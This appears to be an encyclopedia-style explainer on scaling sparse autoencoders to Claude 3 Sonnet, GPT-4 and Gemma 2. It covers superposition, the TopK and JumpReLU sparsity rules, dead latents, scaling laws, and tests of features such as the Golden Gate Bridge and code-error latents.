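# Scaling sparse autoencoders to large language models: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

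## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why was it scaled up?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal numbers a larger language model computes while processing a word and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that a person could see which concepts the model represents as it processes a text. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. By 2023 it had given good results on very small language models. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried it on much larger ones.

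### Why single neurons explain little

A neuron in a neural network computes a single number from the outputs of the layer before it. Networks would be easier to interpret one neuron at a time if each neuron tracked one recognisable thing, but only some do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads. It also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate that neuron as strongly as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no visual property in common.

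Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The problem compounds across layers. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Neurons with a single meaning seem to be even rarer in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

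### Features as directions

The alternative is to look at combinations of neurons. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). A layer with 512 neurons gives an activation of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer also adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising than single neurons, because one could in principle rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. The coordinates would then be different, but the model would behave exactly as before.

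A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Pinning the idea down further is awkward. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three definitions and leaned towards calling a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If features with directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is simply

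$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of embeddings got 75% of them right on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The choice of features matters too. Linear readouts trained on a model that plays the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

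The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a straight direction, already has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe but hard to falsify. SAEs rely on an intermediate form, that enough of what matters in an activation is a sum of directions.

### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

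If features are directions, a network can represent more of them than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is the claim that networks do this. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions that are all exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the dimension. An active feature then makes the others look slightly active as well, which is called interference.

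A small case shows both the trick and its limit. Take three features in two dimensions and give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. Any two different directions here have a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is $w_1$ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, changes the readings to 1, 0 and 0. These match the true strengths exactly, even though the three features share two dimensions.

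If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is $w_1 + w_2$, and the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. The readout for feature 3 is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no features are active.

So the scheme works only when features are rarely active at the same time. If each of the three is active half the time, independently of the others, then 57% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the readout gets those wrong. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure falls to 1%. Real features may well be like the second case, because most tokens in a large body of text have nothing to do with, for example, Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues).

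Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of synthetic features $x$ into fewer dimensions and recover it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, learned during training. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

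The pentagon also shows what the bias $b$ is for. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of about +0.31 for each of its neighbours. A ReLU alone keeps these readings because they are positive, but a negative bias can push them below zero so that the ReLU removes them.

These demonstrations show that superposition can happen, but they use networks built to make it easy to see. Polysemantic neurons in a real model are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network could keep its features exactly at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

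### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses hold, each activation is a mixture of unknown directions with unknown strengths. Finding both from many examples is called dictionary learning. An SAE is an approximate, two-layer method for doing this that takes relatively little compute.

The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and produces a much longer list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero:

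$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the strength of one latent. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern that the latent detects, and the bias sets how strong the match must be before the latent becomes active. The second layer, the decoder, holds one direction $d_i$ for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

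The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the original activation. During training the language model stays fixed, and the SAE's weights change so as to lower a loss with two parts. In the versions of 2023 it was

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Training must also control the length of the directions $d_i$, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate. Later projects used other rules to enforce sparsity. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent is something the SAE has learned and may not match a feature of the model.

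An SAE needs a sparsity penalty because accurate reconstruction alone doesn't determine which directions it should learn. With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of directions. In the toy case above, an SAE with four latents pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct any activation perfectly. But it would need two active latents to represent $w_2$, "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, for a total penalty of 1.37. An SAE with a latent along $w_2$ needs only that one, for a penalty of 1. If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a dictionary of those directions should have the lowest penalty, and training should move towards it without the concepts being specified in advance.

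That is a reason for hope, but not a guarantee. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible activation, which would make it perfectly accurate, maximally sparse and useless. An outside check is therefore needed, and the model's output can provide one because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them. If changing a latent also changes the output as you would expect from the latent's apparent meaning, this is independent evidence that the interpretation is right.

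Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods of dictionary learning but chose the SAE, partly because it can be trained on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE uses a linear map and a ReLU, so it is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

### The small-model work of 2022 and 2023

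*Toy Models of Superposition* left two main options: train models without superposition, or accept superposition and untangle the features afterwards. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on the first but gave it up because training can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even without superposition. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

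On the second route, Lee Sharkey and colleagues had early results with SAEs, and two fuller studies followed in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the text that activates it, then predict its activity on new text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. On average, the latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The latents' lead was large in early layers but almost gone in the last. Individual scores were modest and uneven, and the first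 five latents in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. The model should complete a prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They replaced latent values with those from a version of the prompt with a different name, and found that shifting the model's prediction took fewer replacements with latents than with principal components.

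Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined a much smaller model much more closely. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations. The latent they studied in most detail responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that correlated best with the latent responded to a mix of non-English languages, so examining individual neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

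A blinded annotator then rated samples of latents and neurons on a scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator could not form a guess. These ratings covered only 162 items and came from one person, who was an author of the paper, but a language model also rated latents higher than neurons.

Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and using one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. Larger SAEs also had more specific latents. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 had three for base64: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This replacement of one latent by several more specific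 ones is called feature splitting, and it left open how many latents would be enough even for a model this small.

### The question in early 2024

Scaling SAEs from a one-layer model to a commercial chatbot looked difficult. Bricken and colleagues considered a single layer with 10,000 neurons and an SAE with 100 times as many latents. The encoder and decoder would each need 10 billion weights, giving the SAE about 20 billion parameters for that one layer. Many features would also be so rare that the SAE might have to process much of the language model's training text for them to appear often enough. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that training the SAE would take more compute than training the model.

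Anthropic was nevertheless optimistic. Its announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, predicted that the next main obstacle would be engineering rather than science. Looking back on the period, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also left open the possibility that large models might work so differently from small ones that the method would fail however much was spent on it. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), nobody had yet shown that the existing training methods scaled well.

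Three teams took up the question within about ten weeks. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published SAEs with up to 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One of these latents became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On 6 June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and a new method for training it. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the larger Gemma 2 27B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) described these SAEs in *Gemma Scope* in August.

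## How were the large sparse autoencoders trained, and what did size buy?

The three projects trained the same kind of two-layer network, but they used different rules to keep most latents at zero and split their compute differently between making each SAE larger and covering more layers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
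| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B |
| Layers covered | The middle layer | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B |
| Latents per SAE | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | About 16,000 to 1 million (over 30 million in total) |
| Training tokens | | 40 billion | 4 to 16 billion per SAE |
| Sparsity rule | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
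| Dead latents | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% | |
| Public release | Examples of text that activates the latents | A viewer for the GPT-4 SAE; code and full SAEs for the small open model GPT-2 small | The weights of all the SAEs |

### Three ways to keep most latents inactive

Anthropic kept the ReLU and the penalty of 2023, with one small change. Templeton and colleagues minimised

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

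The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of each latent's direction, replaces the separate control on length that the earlier loss needed. A penalty on the sum of the strengths is called an L1 penalty.

L1 is a stand-in for L0, the number of latents active on a token, which researchers want to keep low. L0 is hard to train on because it stays the same when a strength moves from 0.9 to 0.8, so gradient descent (training by many small downhill steps) has no slope to follow. L1 does change, but it also penalises an active latent for being strong. Suppose an activation consists of a single direction of length 1 at strength $a$, and the SAE reconstructs it with strength $f$. The SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$ instead of $f = a$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.9. This bias is called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed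 that it significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of how much compute they used.

The ReLU is part of the problem. In the pentagon of five features, one active feature caused a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the general trade-off, in which a ReLU SAE either lets false activations through or underestimates the real ones. Both of the other rules avoid this trade-off by separating the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength.

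OpenAI's TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Researchers choose L0 directly through $k$, so the loss is only the reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, with no sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to tune.

Gao and colleagues checked that TopK prevents shrinkage. In trained SAEs, they froze the directions and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, the best strengths were higher on average than those the SAE had produced, but for TopK SAEs they were not. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two, so TopK SAEs must also have better directions or a better selection of active latents.

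TopK has drawbacks too. It uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, though some tokens presumably need more than others, and Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal". Their SAEs also became tuned to the $k$ used in training, and the error rose when they later allowed many more latents. Adding a second loss term with $4k$ latents fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at $k$ itself. Finding the $k$ most active latents also requires comparing latents with each other, which is awkward when a large SAE's latents are split across hundreds of chips.

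DeepMind's JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the encoder's reading for latent $i$, then

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the loss penalises L0 itself:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

In the pentagon, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the false readings of 0.31 and leave the true reading at 1. The number of active latents can also vary from token to token.

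The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes the output on any one token, so the ordinary gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly. Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on the few tokens where its reading was barely above it. On each of those tokens, the loss falls by $\lambda$ but rises by the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this balance from tokens whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold, and used the estimate in place of the zero gradient. This is called a straight-through estimator. The threshold rises if the latent contributes less than $\lambda$ on those borderline tokens and falls if it contributes more.

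The width of the window is an extra setting to tune, since a narrow window gives noisy estimates and a wide one gives biased estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK ones at the same L0, and often slightly better, though this comparison comes from the team that designed JumpReLU. Both rules produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

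### Latents that never activate

Another problem with large SAEs was that many of their latents stopped activating during training. Ordinary training cannot revive them, because a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction gets no gradient from it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. By this measure, Templeton and colleagues found that 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones (about 12 million compared with 2.7 million).

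OpenAI's SAE was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live latents, about 15 million. Gao and colleagues had seen up to 90% of latents die in tests without countermeasures, and they credited two changes for the improvement. The first was to start each latent's encoder pattern parallel to its decoder direction, so that at the beginning of training each latent detects the same direction that it writes. The second was an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. It takes the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and uses the 512 dead latents with the highest readings to produce an estimate of it, $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

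$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The second term pulls dead latents towards whatever the SAE is currently missing, and adds only about 10% to the compute.

Anthropic's team had independently arrived at the same initialization, so the auxiliary loss may explain more of the difference between 65% and 7%. It is hard to be sure because the two projects also used different models, layers and sparsity rules. The percentages also depend on how "dead" is defined. A latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million, even if it worked perfectly.

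### How much accuracy more latents buy

Training one of these SAEs took so much compute that both companies first fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones. The compute needed is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute when they made the best choice of latents and steps for each compute budget. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent SAE. All three of their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

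Gao and colleagues published a formula with numbers. They measured normalized MSE, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. For the best SAE at a given compute budget they found

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. At $C = 10^{-7}$ this gives 0.31, and at $C = 10^{-5}$ it gives 0.24. The exponent is small, so progress is slow: ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times as much. Extrapolating the formula to $C = 1$, far beyond the runs behind it, gives an error of 0.15 for an SAE that took as much compute as GPT-4 itself.

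Gao and colleagues were wary of this first law. The purpose of an SAE is to find good latents, and a larger SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately simply because it has more latents to choose from. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted a law for the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

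The first term shrinks as latents are added, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so it remains however many are added.

For $k = 32$ the law works out as follows:

| Latents | Part that more latents can reduce | Floor | Normalized MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| $2^{16}$ (about 66,000) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Using four times as many latents removed a fifth of the reducible error. The same formula predicts an error of about 0.30 at 16 million latents, although that is again a long extrapolation. Two-thirds of that error is a floor that adding more latents would not remove. The floor may reflect noise in the activations or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

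Allowing more active latents reduces the error more. With $2^{16}$ latents, going from $k = 32$ to $k = 128$ lowers the predicted error from 0.45 to 0.36, and also lowers the floor slightly. But reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, and a larger $k$ means that each token takes more latents to explain.

Larger SAEs also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so four times as many latents needed about 2.5 times as many tokens and ten times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expected that the number of tokens would eventually have to grow faster than this, because otherwise each latent would see almost no relevant examples. They didn't have enough compute to train their own 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

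In a series of models built like GPT-4 but of different sizes, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error at $k = 32$, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. Compute also remained a concern, as it had been in 2023. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. They thought it quite likely that even the layer they studied had orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

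### What GPT-4 lost

Mistakes of the same size count equally toward reconstruction error, but some affect the model's predictions much more than others. Downstream loss is a more direct test. It measures how well the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. With the 16-million SAE in place, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By an older measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%.

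Both figures come from Gao and colleagues, and they describe the same increase in loss. The older measure, often called loss recovered, compares the SAE with the result of setting the activations to zero:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. Suppose the model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero. An SAE that gives a loss of 2.18 has recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. But loss falls so slowly as language models grow that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can easily have a loss just 0.18 higher.

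The 10% figure is more informative, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a great deal. The figures of 79% and 94.5% for the 2023 one-layer model also used zero as the baseline, but that meant removing one layer's contribution, which does less damage than zeroing the whole residual stream.

Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar difference in Gemma 2. Their SAEs left about the same fraction of variance unexplained at every site, but errors in the residual stream raised the model's loss more than errors in the output of a single block. All later layers depend on the residual stream, while any one block adds only a small part of it. Low reconstruction error is therefore a weaker guarantee of a small increase in loss for SAEs trained on the residual stream, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were.

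### Gemma Scope: covering every layer

Gemma Scope has about as many latents in total as Anthropic's largest SAE, but they are spread over more than 400 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three points in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP block (which holds the layer's neurons), and the residual stream after both. They released several versions of each SAE with different sparsity, making over 2,000 sets of weights in total. Most SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and only a few layers have one with a million.

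An SAE on one layer can show which latents are active there, but not how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them. Tracing a computation from step to step, called circuit analysis, requires latents at each stage. Outside researchers also couldn't access the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, but anyone can download Gemma 2 and its SAEs and experiment on both.

Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It also stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100,000 gigabytes. The team needed the same data for many SAEs, and keeping it on disk was at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate it.

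### Later open suites

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, including the largest, which the first release covered only partly. Every SAE also has a second version, trained further on conversations, for the chat-tuned model. The widest SAEs again have about a million latents.

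Several changes address problems from 2024. A new penalty steers L0 towards a chosen target, so researchers can set the sparsity almost as directly as with TopK while still letting it vary between tokens. Another penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also briefly trained a few SAEs further on the model's own predictions, so that they would preserve what matters for the output as well as the activations.

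The suite also includes tools that work across layers. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts its output from a few active latents, so it models what the block computes. Each latent in a crosscoder can write to several layers. Templeton and colleagues had suspected that large models spread single features over several layers, in which case a separate SAE for each layer would capture only fragments of them. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in using such tools on real problems than in designing new kinds of SAE.

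Other groups have released SAEs for larger or more varied models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers a model with more than twice as many parameters as the largest in either Gemma suite. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), released in May 2026, provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The team used TopK with 50 or 100 active latents and OpenAI's auxiliary loss, also weighted at 1/32, and reported a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the SAEs. The widest has about 131,000 latents, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4.

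## Do the features mean what their labels say, and are they useful?

Training an SAE gives each latent a direction but no label. A person or a language model chooses the label afterwards, usually by reading text on which the latent is active. If a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is accurate, the latent should be active only when the text is about the bridge (specificity) and whenever the text is about the bridge (sensitivity). Changing the latent should also change the model's output in ways that involve the bridge. Each of these three properties needs a separate test.

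### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To test specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, rate about 1,000 activations of this latent from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly matches the activating words). Ratings were consistently high where the latent was strongly active. When weakly active, it was less specific and also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The model may represent these as related ideas, the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features, or the weak activity may be interference. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they worried less about weak activations because strong ones affect the output most.

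Sensitivity, or how reliably the latent activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, was harder to test because it requires an unbiased collection of texts that mention the bridge. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports only a basic check, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The latent had the highest average activation of any in the SAE in every language tested. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. So the latent doesn't simply detect the English words "Golden Gate". But the opening of an encyclopedia article is a very easy case, and the check doesn't estimate how often the latent misses a passing mention.

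The third test was clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value $c$ while the model runs. The researchers replace $f_i(x)$ with $c$ in the reconstruction, then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, and the new activation is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Clamping a latent changes only the amount of its direction $d_i$, so it avoids the rise in downstream loss that comes from using the whole reconstruction. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its highest observed value made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. The latent is normally inactive in conversations about the model's identity, so this result is independent evidence for the label.

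Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a clamped version, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration made the effect easy to see, but it set the latent far above any value that occurs naturally, so it is weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strength.

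### Errors in code

A latent for a famous bridge could match its label in many cases just by recognising names. The code error feature, from the SAE with 1 million latents, is harder to explain this way. Templeton and colleagues first saw it respond to a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right". It was active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, invalid inputs to functions and attempts to add text to a number.

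Templeton and colleagues then clamped the latent. At three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program. At minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have had without the bug. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the typo corrected, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They didn't claim that the latent covers all errors, and they suspected that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

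Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Clamping it at five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and describe the function as returning the sum of its inputs. The program contained no addition, so the latent seems to represent what the code does.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, bias, security vulnerabilities and biological weapons. Clamping several of them changed the output in ways that matched their labels. They warned that finding these latents doesn't show that the model acts on them, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

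### Active latents and important latents

Clamping shows that a latent can affect the output, but not that it does so on an ordinary prompt. To study this, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer, Sacramento, requires several steps: Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and Sacramento is California's capital.

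The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. But the Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

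Removing latents one at a time is slow, because the model has to run again for each one. Attribution is a cheaper estimate that multiplies a latent's activity by the effect that a small step along its direction would have:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(\text{logit}_{\text{Sacramento}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

Attribution estimates how much each latent contributes to a logit, the model's raw score for a possible next token. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten that mattered most. A list of the most active latents can be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even when every label is right.

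As a check, the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as they should. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

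### Do typical latents hold up?

The latents above were among the most striking of millions. For a fairer sample, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus scored them using the 2023 explain-and-predict method, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. Random latents also scored higher than random neurons on the 0 to 3 scale.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. Gao and colleagues reported that many random activations of their GPT-4 latents were not monosemantic, meaning they didn't fit a single concept. A latent's strongest activations can fit one concept much better than a random sample of its activations does.

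Gao and colleagues also described how an explanation can score well and still be wrong. One latent in earlier work was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" got a high score. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them after "don't" or "can't". The explanation covers all 50 tokens on which the latent is active, so it has 100% recall and passes the specificity test. But the latent is active on only 50 of the 1,000 tokens the explanation picks out, so the explanation has 5% precision and fails the sensitivity test. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. Checking precision with GPT-4 was also extremely expensive.

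OpenAI's researchers also used a method that needed less compute and described each latent by short patterns of tokens. On GPT-2 small, these descriptions had over 1.5 times as much recall for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. Human ratings differed less when Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had people judge latents from JumpReLU SAEs and competing types, including TopK. All the types seemed about equally interpretable, so improvements in reconstruction had not made the latents noticeably clearer to people.

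Neurons may also be too easy a baseline. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions researchers kept close to their random starting points. These scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features, though this doesn't account for the results of the code error experiments.

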